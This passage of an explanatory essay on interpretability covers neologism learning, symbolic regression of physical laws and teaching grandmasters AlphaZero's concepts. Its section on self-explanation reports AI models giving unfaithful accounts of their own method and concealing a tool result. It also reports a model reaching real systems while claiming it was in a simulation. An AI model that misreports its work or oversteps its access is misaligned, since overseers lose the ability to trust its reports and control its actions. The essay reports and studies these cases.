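If the existing vocabulary is the obstacle, one can add new words to it. Hewitt and colleagues proposed this in their position paper, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in detail in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding, keeping all the model's existing weights fixed. Each training example was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and an answer that showed the concept.

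They taught the model words for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. Then they asked the model what each word meant, although it had seen no definition. To check its replies, they removed the new word from the prompt and put the model's own synonym or description in its place, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The score is

(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

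so 0% means no effect and 100% means as much of the concept as in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

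A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the longer descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Most of these descriptions worked well, but a description can be effective without being accurate. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemini recommended random strings of characters, unfinished sentences and misspellings. Following this description scored 127%, but a person reading it would expect nonsense, whereas the examples were only meant to be incorrect.

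Some of the synonyms make no sense to people. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, or about 65% on the scale above. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. Brevity is a familiar concept, but the models connect it with a word that people would not.

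Another experiment came closer to a concept of the machine's own. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. This definition is easy to understand, but a reader would struggle to judge which answers meet it. The new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in Gemma's prompt. For short answers, however, the examples worked better than the word.

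In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the concept and could collect examples of it. To name a divergent concept, they would have to choose examples using a measure from inside the model, such as how strongly a feature activates. The model might then use the new word reliably while people still did not know what it meant.

### When a model explains its own method

When asked how it reached an answer, a model can give a clear, sensible and false explanation. The Anthropic researchers who traced the rabbit rhyme in 2025 also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the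 1 and added the tens.

People learn to add this way at school, and the model had presumably picked up the explanation from text people wrote. It also learned to add during training, but nothing required its method to match its explanation. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what the model computes. A plug-in test might not expose the mistake, because a model that did carry the 1 would also answer 95.

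In a related case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, so a user would naturally have assumed that the number came from the tool. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and a separate method for tracing features supported this.

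The same problem affects the reasoning that models write out before they act. Pierucci and colleagues recount incidents from 2026 in which a Claude model reached real computer systems during a misconfigured security test. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not, and making the truth clearer did not reliably stop it. Anthropic then warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. The problem arises even with familiar concepts such as addition and simulation.

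### Pointing to a representation without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between designating a representation and interpreting it. Designating a representation means establishing which one is being discussed, for instance by giving its coordinates or the procedure that isolates it. Interpreting it means saying, in human concepts, what it distinguishes. A new word for an unknown feature would at first only designate it. Similarly, researchers can describe how sperm whales' calls vary in rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, but they still know little about what the calls are for.

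Pierucci and colleagues argue that interpretation might have limits because a model could have more properties than there are descriptions. They define a property as any set of internal states, so "the refusal direction is above a certain threshold" describes one property. Descriptions are countable because each is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be listed, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. If a model has infinitely many possible states, as it would if activations could take any real value, Cantor's theorem implies that its properties can't all be listed.

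A small table shows why. Each row is a description and records whether it includes each state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Description 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Description 3 | no | yes | **no** |

Reversing the diagonal gives "no, no, yes", a property that differs from each description in at least one place. The same construction works on an infinite list, so some properties have no finite description.

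Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that someone could then describe any property by listing the states that have it. In practice, though, the list may be far too long to use. A layer with 768 numbers of 16 bits each has up to 2^12,288 states.

The infinite version also doesn't show that a trained network has concepts that can't be described. A program and a finite list of weights fully describe the network, so anything it computes has a finite description too, such as "the inputs for which this network's feature 212 is above 3". No such network computes the properties that have no finite description. The same argument could be made about a person's brain states, and it would not show that anyone has thoughts they can't express.

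Nobody can understand a network by reading its billions of weights, so it matters whether a distinction has a description short enough for people to grasp. Nanda and colleagues found such a description, a few lines of trigonometry, for the networks that add modulo 113. Other networks may have none. The counting argument can't show whether any particular concept has one, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether models use concepts beyond human reach is an empirical question.

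### Could we recognise an untranslatable concept?

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that a wholly untranslatable way of thinking made sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we can recognise something as a language only by interpreting some of it. If we could not translate any of a stranger's noises, that would also be evidence that they were not speech. To say that the stranger had a different but largely true picture of the world, we would need to understand truth independently of translation, and Davidson thought we could not.

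Davidson also questioned whether partial failures of translation show that people have different concepts. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl", another kind of two-masted boat. The companion may have misjudged the position of a mast, or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can work out which is more likely only by assuming that we agree about most other things. He concluded that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

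Davidson's argument against total untranslatability has little bearing on language models, which learn from human text and share many human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues claim only that some representations may fall outside what is shared. They can also examine and change the model's internals, which gives them evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks. A pattern that recurs in similar situations and has consistent effects clearly plays a role in the model, whether or not anyone can translate it.

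Davidson's challenge also applies to whether the pattern represents anything. By Pierucci and colleagues' definition, a representation has to track some regularity. Researchers who can say which regularity the pattern tracks have begun to translate it. Otherwise, they know that the pattern matters to the computation but have less reason to call it a concept. An electronic nose suggests an intermediate case, in which researchers can list the mixtures that produce a signal without knowing what the mixtures have in common.

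### Experiments on meaning

Pierucci and colleagues would leave the question of meaning until last and begin with structures that recur and have consistent effects. In their notation, a structure *Z* matters to an outcome *Y* if

*P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + *δ*)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

The "do" means that researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. The outcome need not make sense to people, and could be whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. Researchers would choose the outcome in advance and then calculate a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results given a specific effect divided by their probability given general disruption. A Bayes factor of 8 would mean that the results are eight times as probable given a specific effect as given general disruption.

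A more speculative experiment looks between concepts that people don't place on a common scale, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the model represents them as *z*ₐ and *z*ᵦ, researchers can move gradually from one to the other:

*z*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*z*ₐ + *αz*ᵦ

At *α* = 0.5 the activation is halfway between them. A halfway point exists between any two lists of numbers, so its existence proves nothing. It would be interesting if the points in between changed the model's writing smoothly and repeatably, in a way that no familiar idea explained.

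Researchers would then try to label what they found. A good label would show that the concept could be translated, but repeated bad labels might only mean that the labellers were poor. In the experiments with new words, the model's description of frequent use of "like" achieved 32% of the intended effect, although a person can explain that concept in one sentence.

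## Turning what a model has learned into a formula

Some concepts are easier to express in equations than in words. For example, the method small networks use to add modulo 113 can be stated exactly in a few lines of trigonometry. Physicists who train networks on moving objects therefore often try to extract a formula. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes this as more informative than working out which inputs matter, but harder.

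### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces given data. The computer looks for both the form of the equation and its constants, whereas in ordinary regression the researcher chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the constants. A typical program combines variables, constants and operations into many candidate formulas, keeps those that are short and accurate, and varies and recombines them over many rounds.

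A longer formula can usually fit the data a little better, so the program has to judge whether the extra length is worthwhile. One common score is

score = (log of previous error − log of new error) / added complexity

where complexity counts the variables, constants and operations. Suppose the data come from a force that weakens with the square of the distance *r*. The errors below are invented.

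| Candidate | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.4 | – |
| *a* / *r* | 3 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| *a* / (*r* × *r*) | 5 | 0.001 | **2.30** |
| *a* / (*r* × *r*) + *b* × *r* | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

The inverse-square formula wins, although adding *b* × *r* would reduce the error slightly.

The search becomes impractical when a law has several unknown parts. If a law combines two unknown functions and each has a billion candidates, the program has to test 10¹⁸ combinations. But if a neural network has already learned the two functions separately, the program can fit them one at a time and test only two billion formulas.

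### Making a network's messages short

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used this shortcut to recover force laws from simulations of four or eight particles. Their graph network has two trainable parts. One takes a pair of particles and produces a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and the other part turns the total into a prediction of the particle's acceleration:

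message from *j* to *i* = *f*(particle *i*, particle *j*)

acceleration of *i* = *g*(particle *i*, sum of messages to *i*)

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the work, pointed out this correspondence. But the training data contained only accelerations, so nothing required the messages to represent forces. When a message could hold 100 numbers, the network spread the information among them, and the numbers had almost no simple relation to the forces.

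The researchers tried several ways of making the messages more compact. One limited each message to as many numbers as the simulated space had dimensions. Another kept all 100 numbers but penalised their total size, as in a sparse autoencoder, which pushes most of them towards zero. The researchers then tested how well a weighted sum of the true force components could reproduce the message numbers that varied most. The table shows the results for two-dimensional simulations, with 1 being a perfect match.

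| Force | 100 numbers, no penalty | Two numbers | 100 numbers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attraction weakening as 1/*r*² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Both methods worked for springs and for attraction, but the penalty failed for electric charges.

Symbolic regression on one of the message numbers for springs gave a formula that, apart from a tiny constant and rounding, is

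(0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*)

Here Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles. The springs have a natural length of 1, so the horizontal component of the true force is proportional to Δ*x*(1 − 1/*r*) and the vertical component to Δ*y*(1 − 1/*r*). The network had found the correct law, but each number in its messages was a mixture of the two components. It could use a mixture because the second part of the network learned to convert it back. The mixture had to be a weighted sum because the network adds the messages before converting them.

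Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much the density around a halo exceeds the average. Using 215,854 simulated halos, they obtained

*δ*ᵢ = *C*₁ + *e*ᵢ / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*ᵢ), with *e*ᵢ = Σ (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*d*ᵢⱼ)^*C*₇)

where *M* is a halo's mass, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and each *C* is a fitted constant. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. The new formula has seven constants and the old one three, so some of the improvement may come from its flexibility.

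A test on unfamiliar data is more convincing. The researchers left out the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the procedure, and got a formula of the same form. On the omitted halos, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

### Gravitation from the solar system

Newton's law of gravitation offers a test with a known answer. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They did not supply the masses. Each body had an adjustable number instead, which training set along with the network's weights. They then ran symbolic regression on the learned force. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the best was

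**F** = −*G M*₁*M*₂ **r** / *r*³

where **r** is the displacement between two bodies and *r* its length. This is Newton's law, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. The adjustable numbers differed from the true masses by about 9% on average. When the researchers replaced the learned force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network had.

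Much of Newton's mechanics was built into the network. It calculated a body's acceleration by dividing the total of the messages by the body's adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, and it is why the number can be interpreted as a mass. The division also ruled out the mixtures that appeared with the springs, because no later part of the network could undo them. For every pair of bodies, the network calculated the force on one and applied the exact opposite force to the other, as Newton's third law requires.

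The researchers made other choices that helped. They gave the network only differences in position, so the force it learned could not depend on where the solar system was, and they randomly rotated the training data to make the force less likely to depend on direction. They used spherical coordinates and logarithmic units, gave the symbolic regression distance as a variable, and allowed it only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The method still had to find from the data how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the rediscovery would have been impossible without such assumptions, and they see the method as a tool for scientists who already know a good deal about a system.

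### Letting a network choose the variables

Lemos and colleagues decided in advance that the law should relate positions and masses. In *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, Floryan (2021) observes that researchers usually choose such variables by convenience and intuition. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried instead to get the variables from networks trained only on video. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including a pendulum, a lava lamp and a flame.

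One video frame contained 49,152 numbers, but a pendulum's state can be described with only two, its angle and its angular velocity. In the first stage, a network compressed two consecutive frames into a much shorter list, for example 64 numbers, and used it to predict the next two frames. The researchers then estimated how many independent variables the lists contained. If the lists lie on a surface with *d* dimensions, the number of them within a small distance *s* of one list grows as *s*^*d*. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the count if the lists lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a sheet. Finally, a second network compressed each list into *d* numbers.

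The estimates were 2 for a single pendulum, 4 for a rigid double pendulum and 6 for an elastic one, all matching the textbook values. The researchers had rounded them to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so this step also relied on some textbook mechanics.

The two variables learned for the pendulum contained much of the same information as its angle and angular velocity, but in a different form. Another network, trained on labelled examples, could convert them into the angle with an error of about 6 degrees and the angular velocity with an error of about 43 degrees per second. Chen and colleagues saw symmetrical patterns when they plotted the learned variables, but they left translating the variables of less familiar systems into readable physics to future work.

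### One pendulum, two sets of variables

To see why a network might choose unfamiliar variables, consider a pendulum with angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*. In dimensionless units, which remove the constants for gravity and length, its motion follows

*θ*′ = *ω*

*ω*′ = −sin *θ*

where the dash means rate of change. Now define *u* = *θ* + *ω* and *v* = *θ* − *ω*. No information is lost, because *θ* = (*u* + *v*)/2 and *ω* = (*u* − *v*)/2. Substituting these gives

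*u*′ = (*u* − *v*)/2 − sin((*u* + *v*)/2)

*v*′ = (*u* − *v*)/2 + sin((*u* + *v*)/2)

The table shows the same short movement as predicted by each set of equations, with each rate of change multiplied by a time step of 0.1.

| | *θ* and *ω* | *u* and *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 and 0.200 | 0.700 and 0.300 |
| Rates of change | 0.200 and −0.479 | −0.279 and 0.679 |
| After 0.1 | 0.520 and 0.152 | 0.672 and 0.368 |
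| Converted to *θ* and *ω* | 0.520 and 0.152 | 0.520 and 0.152 |

The predictions are identical, but the laws are easier to read in *θ* and *ω*. Those equations show that the velocity changes the angle and that gravity's effect depends on the angle alone, while the equations for *u* and *v* mix these effects. Similarly, the energy, *ω*²/2 + 1 − cos *θ*, has one term that depends only on motion, and the rest depends only on height. With *u* and *v*, it becomes (*u* − *v*)²/8 + 1 − cos((*u* + *v*)/2), and both terms depend on both variables. A physicist would also hesitate to add an angle to a velocity, since they normally have different units, whereas a network works with plain numbers.

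A set of variables is identifiable if no other set fits the data equally well. The pendulum's variables are not identifiable from its motion, because any reversible conversion of *θ* and *ω* gives another pair that predicts just as well. Smooth conversions of this kind keep the number of variables the same, which is why Chen and colleagues could estimate that number. More video would not help to choose between two such pairs, because they give the same predictions for every possible swing, unlike Goodman's "grue" and "green", which give different predictions for emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

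The choice narrows if we also assume that one variable is the rate of change of the other. This rules out *u* and *v* but not 2*θ* and 2*ω*. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) adds a requirement that the learned variables change smoothly, but *u* and *v* would satisfy it too.

Constants can also be unidentifiable. In Lemos and colleagues' study, the largest errors were in the masses of bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration due to gravity, so it can be inferred only from how the planet moves other things.

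### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

A network may also predict very well without using the textbook quantities in any form. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force, reasoning that if it already relied on Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few to predict the rest. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples.

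| Sample | Formula recovered, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. A simpler method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law in every sample, so the task was feasible with the right variables.

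Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the formulas it found here may just be bad summaries of scattered errors. The experiment is good evidence that the model did not extend its knowledge of orbits to Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it used five other laws.

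The simulations leave out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's mass hardly affects the data the model was given, which could make the task unfair. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training, so that only distance varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other. The resulting formula was again wrong, with force proportional to *m*₁/*e*^*r*.

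Predicting an orbit does not require a concept of force. Before Newton explained orbits, the astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted them from geometric rules, such as the rule that planets move in ellipses. Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a model trained to predict orbits might instead keep enough information to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict legal moves, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

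Vafa and colleagues attribute Lemos and colleagues' success to the laws of motion built into their network. The network was also trained to predict accelerations, which are forces divided by masses, so it was much closer to the answer than one that learned only from positions.

### Forces that are not equal and opposite

Building physics into a model can also prevent a discovery. Lemos and colleagues' network calculated the force on one body in each pair and reversed it to get the force on the other, so it could never have found two bodies that exert unequal forces on each other. Such pairs seem to occur in dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing small charged particles. Ions stream past each particle and form a wake below it, which attracts other particles. If one ignores the ions, the forces between the particles need not be equal and opposite.

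Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, tracked between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, as they floated in such a plasma. They described each sphere's horizontal motion as

acceleration = sum of forces from other spheres + force from surroundings − *γ* × velocity

with all forces divided by the sphere's mass. One network learned the forces between spheres, another the force from the surroundings, and a third the drag coefficient *γ*. The researchers built in the second law, forces between pairs, and drag proportional to velocity. They did not build in the third law or say how the forces should change with distance.

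The model predicted accelerations in new data with an *R*² above 0.99 in all five experiments. But different combinations of the three forces can produce the same total, so a good fit doesn't show that the model has separated them correctly. To reduce this problem, the researchers limited the inputs to each network. The network for forces between spheres received the horizontal distance between them but not their horizontal positions in the chamber. The researchers also calculated each sphere's mass from the drag and again from the forces between spheres, and the results agreed.

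The learned forces are easy to read as curves. When two nearly identical spheres at different heights were closest horizontally, the lower one pushed the upper one about twice as hard as the upper one pushed back. With a larger difference in height, the upper sphere attracted the lower one, as expected from its wake. At equal heights the forces were equal and opposite, as theory predicts, although the model had no rule that required this.

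Yu and colleagues did not need symbolic regression for this result. For spheres at the same height, they fitted the learned curves with a standard formula for charged particles in a plasma:

force = (*A*/*ρ*)(1/*ρ* + 1/*λ*)*e*^(−*ρ*/*λ*)

Here *ρ* is the distance, *A* depends on the charges, and the screening length *λ* sets how far the force reaches. The formula approximated the curves well but deviated from them systematically, so the charges and screening lengths calculated from it should be treated with some caution.

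The fits contradicted two common assumptions. The screening length was greater between larger spheres, although it should depend only on the plasma. Charge grew as mass to a power that ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure, whereas the simplest theory gives a power of 1/3. A sphere eight times as heavy would have twice the charge with a power of 1/3, and about 5.3 times the charge with a power of 0.80.

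### Is a short equation enough?

Lemos and colleagues argue that compact formulas help scientists interpret what a network has learned and connect it with existing theory. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) object that researchers often confuse a short equation with an interpretable one. They tabulated 16 papers on extracting equations from data and found that all associated interpretability with brevity, but only two also associated it with a physical mechanism.

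Their simplest example is a beam fixed at one end. Suppose that a force *F* bends the free end by

*u* = *λ*₁*F* − *λ*₂*F*²

If *λ*₁ = 4 and *λ*₂ = 1, a force of 2 bends it by 4 units and a force of 3 by only 3. An engineer would see that the formula fails for large forces. They would also recognise one term as ordinary elasticity and the other as stiffening, because they already knew about both effects. If *F* were hours of study and *u* a test result, the equation would be just as short, but it would no longer be clear what its terms meant.

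Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model they can derive this way. By this definition, a long expression can be interpretable. A formula for the energy stored in a stretched material may fill a line with logarithms and exponentials, but an engineer knows what it represents and where it belongs in the theory. The learned forces in the plasma are interpretable for the same reason, although nobody has an exact short formula for them. The expression cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) is very short, but scientists can't use it to explain anything about gravity.

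Rowan and Doostan accept the definition's awkward consequence that scientists could not interpret a new basic principle when they first found it, because there would be nothing more basic to derive it from. The definition also counts the stored energy as interpretable even if it takes the form of an enormous neural network. An engineer would then know what the network calculates but could not tell by looking at it how the material behaves. A short formula does make such behavior easier to see, and in the dark-matter study the formula was also more reliable than the network on unfamiliar data. It seems better to treat knowing what a quantity is as a separate achievement from seeing how it depends on other quantities.

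Rowan and Doostan still see a use for short equations, because someone may later derive them. Kepler had published his three laws of planetary motion by 1619 but did not know why they held. About 70 years later, Newton derived them from his mechanics and the inverse-square law, and the derivation helped confirm his theory. The dark-matter formula may be at a similar stage. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby, heavier halos should count for more, but they left its other differences from the hand-designed formula for a later study.

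## Teaching people a concept by examples: AlphaZero and the grandmasters

Nobody has found a formula or a satisfying name for the concept behind Qc1, but people may be able to learn it anyway. Chess students often practise on puzzles that share a theme, such as a type of sacrifice, and get better at it even if they can't define it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used puzzles the same way to teach four grandmasters the program's concepts. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes the work at greater length.

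### A direction that favours the chosen line

The researchers first needed candidate concepts that nobody had labelled. They selected positions to capture ideas that AlphaZero learned only late in training, and ran its search on each one. The search produces the line of play that AlphaZero chooses, along with other lines that it explored and rated lower. If the choice depends on a concept, positions along the chosen line should score higher on that concept than positions along a rejected one.

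Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activation after *t* moves of a rejected line. The researchers looked for the vector *v* that makes

|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

as small as possible while satisfying

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* up to *T*

where *T* is the number of moves they followed. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of *v* to zero, in line with the definition of a concept as minimal. Read literally, the condition also allows a vector made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to insist on some positive gap between the two scores.

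Suppose a layer has three numbers, *T* is 2 and the required gap is 1. The preferred line gives the activations (3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 1). The vectors (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0) both score the preferred line higher by exactly 1 at each step. Ignoring minus signs, the entries of the first vector add up to 0.8 and those of the second to 0.5. The method therefore picks the second vector, which uses only the first of the layer's three numbers.

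It is easy to find a vector with thousands of entries that fits a few moves, because the moves constrain it very little. Schut says many of the resulting vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to just one position. The researchers used two filters to remove these.

### Concepts missing from human games

The first filter selects concepts that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The researchers took 17,184 positions from each set of games and recorded AlphaZero's activations on them. In layer 19 and in layer 23, which belongs to the part of the network that chooses moves, the activations from AlphaZero's games filled more independent dimensions than those from human games, even though the human positions were more varied. The researchers concentrated on these two layers.

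For each set of games, they used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the *k* directions that capture most of the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the human directions *h*ᵢ and, separately, from AlphaZero's directions *a*ᵢ:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *β*ᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γ*ᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

The numbers *β*ᵢ and *γ*ᵢ are the ones that make each error as small as possible. For example, if *v* is (3, 4), the only human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's only direction is (0, 1), then the human direction leaves an error of 4² = 16 and AlphaZero's leaves 3² = 9, so the novelty is 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts.

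Schut measured novelty numerically, partly to avoid arguing about how closely a new concept resembles known ones. A chess historian might have judged novelty differently. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the measure describes human games only as AlphaZero represents them. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also be mistaken for a new one.

### Teaching a weaker network first

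The second filter tests whether a concept can be taught. The teacher was the finished AlphaZero, and the student was an earlier version saved during training. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version whose top move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of that concept's test positions. This student could play chess but apparently hadn't learned the concept.

The lessons consisted of prototypes, positions that show the concept strongly. To find them, the researchers searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for those in which the concept vector scored the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. They then trained the student to copy the teacher's probabilities for each move *m*, by lowering the total over all prototypes of

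Σ *p*_teacher(*m*) · log(*p*_teacher(*m*) / *p*_student(*m*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.63.

After the student had made 50 passes through the prototypes, the researchers counted how often it chose the teacher's move in prototypes it had not seen. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes learned much faster, reaching a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes of AlphaZero's ordinary training. This filter was far stricter than the first and removed 97.6% of the candidates.

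The comparison rules out the possibility that any lesson from a stronger player would have worked as well. But students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, so they may have learned more than the intended concept. Prototypes may simply be better teaching material, perhaps because they have clearer plans.

Schut also tried to relate AlphaZero's concepts to ones that people had already labelled, by checking which of these tend to occur in the same positions. The resulting graph contained 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%. Some of the links seem informative. In two examples, teaching a student one concept led to more improvement on five linked concepts than on five unlinked ones. But a concept with so many links is still hard to put into words, and the grandmasters received no labels.

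### Four grandmasters

One of the four players was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation without help. In the second, they saw the line that AlphaZero's search selected for each of those puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players mostly received different concepts, which let the researchers test more concepts but made the players harder to compare.

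Every player did better in the third phase. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, based on 12 puzzles per phase for players who had 36 in total and 16 per phase for those who had 48.

| Player | Puzzles in all | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Puzzles solved | Chance of such a gain from the split alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 | 2% |
| 2 | 36 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 | 21% |
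| 3 | 36 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 | 33% |
| 4 | 48 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 | 50% |

The last column is a simple check on luck. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so some players may have got their easier puzzles last. Suppose player 4 learned nothing and would have solved the same 13 of the 32 puzzles in either phase. A random split would put more of those 13 in the third phase exactly half the time, so a gain of one puzzle is no evidence of learning. Player 1's gain would be much less likely to arise by chance.

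Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. If the lesson had no effect, the way the puzzles were split between the two phases would still produce a total gain at least that large about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the four splits as independent, although some players shared puzzles, and it does not account for each concept having the same number of puzzles in both phases. It still suggests that the players probably got better at something.

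The players also described their thinking at each stage. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. According to the summary, the players' comments suggested that they had explicitly understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it was hard to judge how completely.

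### Practice or understanding?

By the third phase, each player had spent a long time on a dozen or more AlphaZero puzzles and had seen the answers. They may have learned a general rule such as "the obvious attacking move is usually wrong here", which could raise their scores on every concept even if they had not grasped any of them. The experiment with the weaker network controlled for this by training a second student on random positions. For the grandmasters, the only reported comparison is with their own earlier scores. A fairer test would give some players the same amount of practice on AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concepts in the final phase.

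The scoring also favoured players who had learned AlphaZero's style of play. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's solution, so a player who found a different but equally strong move got no credit. And because every test position was a strong example of one of the concepts, players never had to recognise a similar-looking position that required a different idea, which people who understand a concept can usually do. A chess teacher might test this with pairs of positions that differ by a single pawn, where the slow queen manoeuvre works in one and loses in the other.

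Schut and colleagues conclude in the published version that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The experiment makes this plausible, and the method is impressive because it turns unlabelled activations into lessons some of the world's best players could use. But the players' gains could come from the particular concepts, from a general feel for AlphaZero's style, or from both. Only gains from the particular concepts would show that a player had learned a specific concept from the machine.

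### No chess puzzles in science

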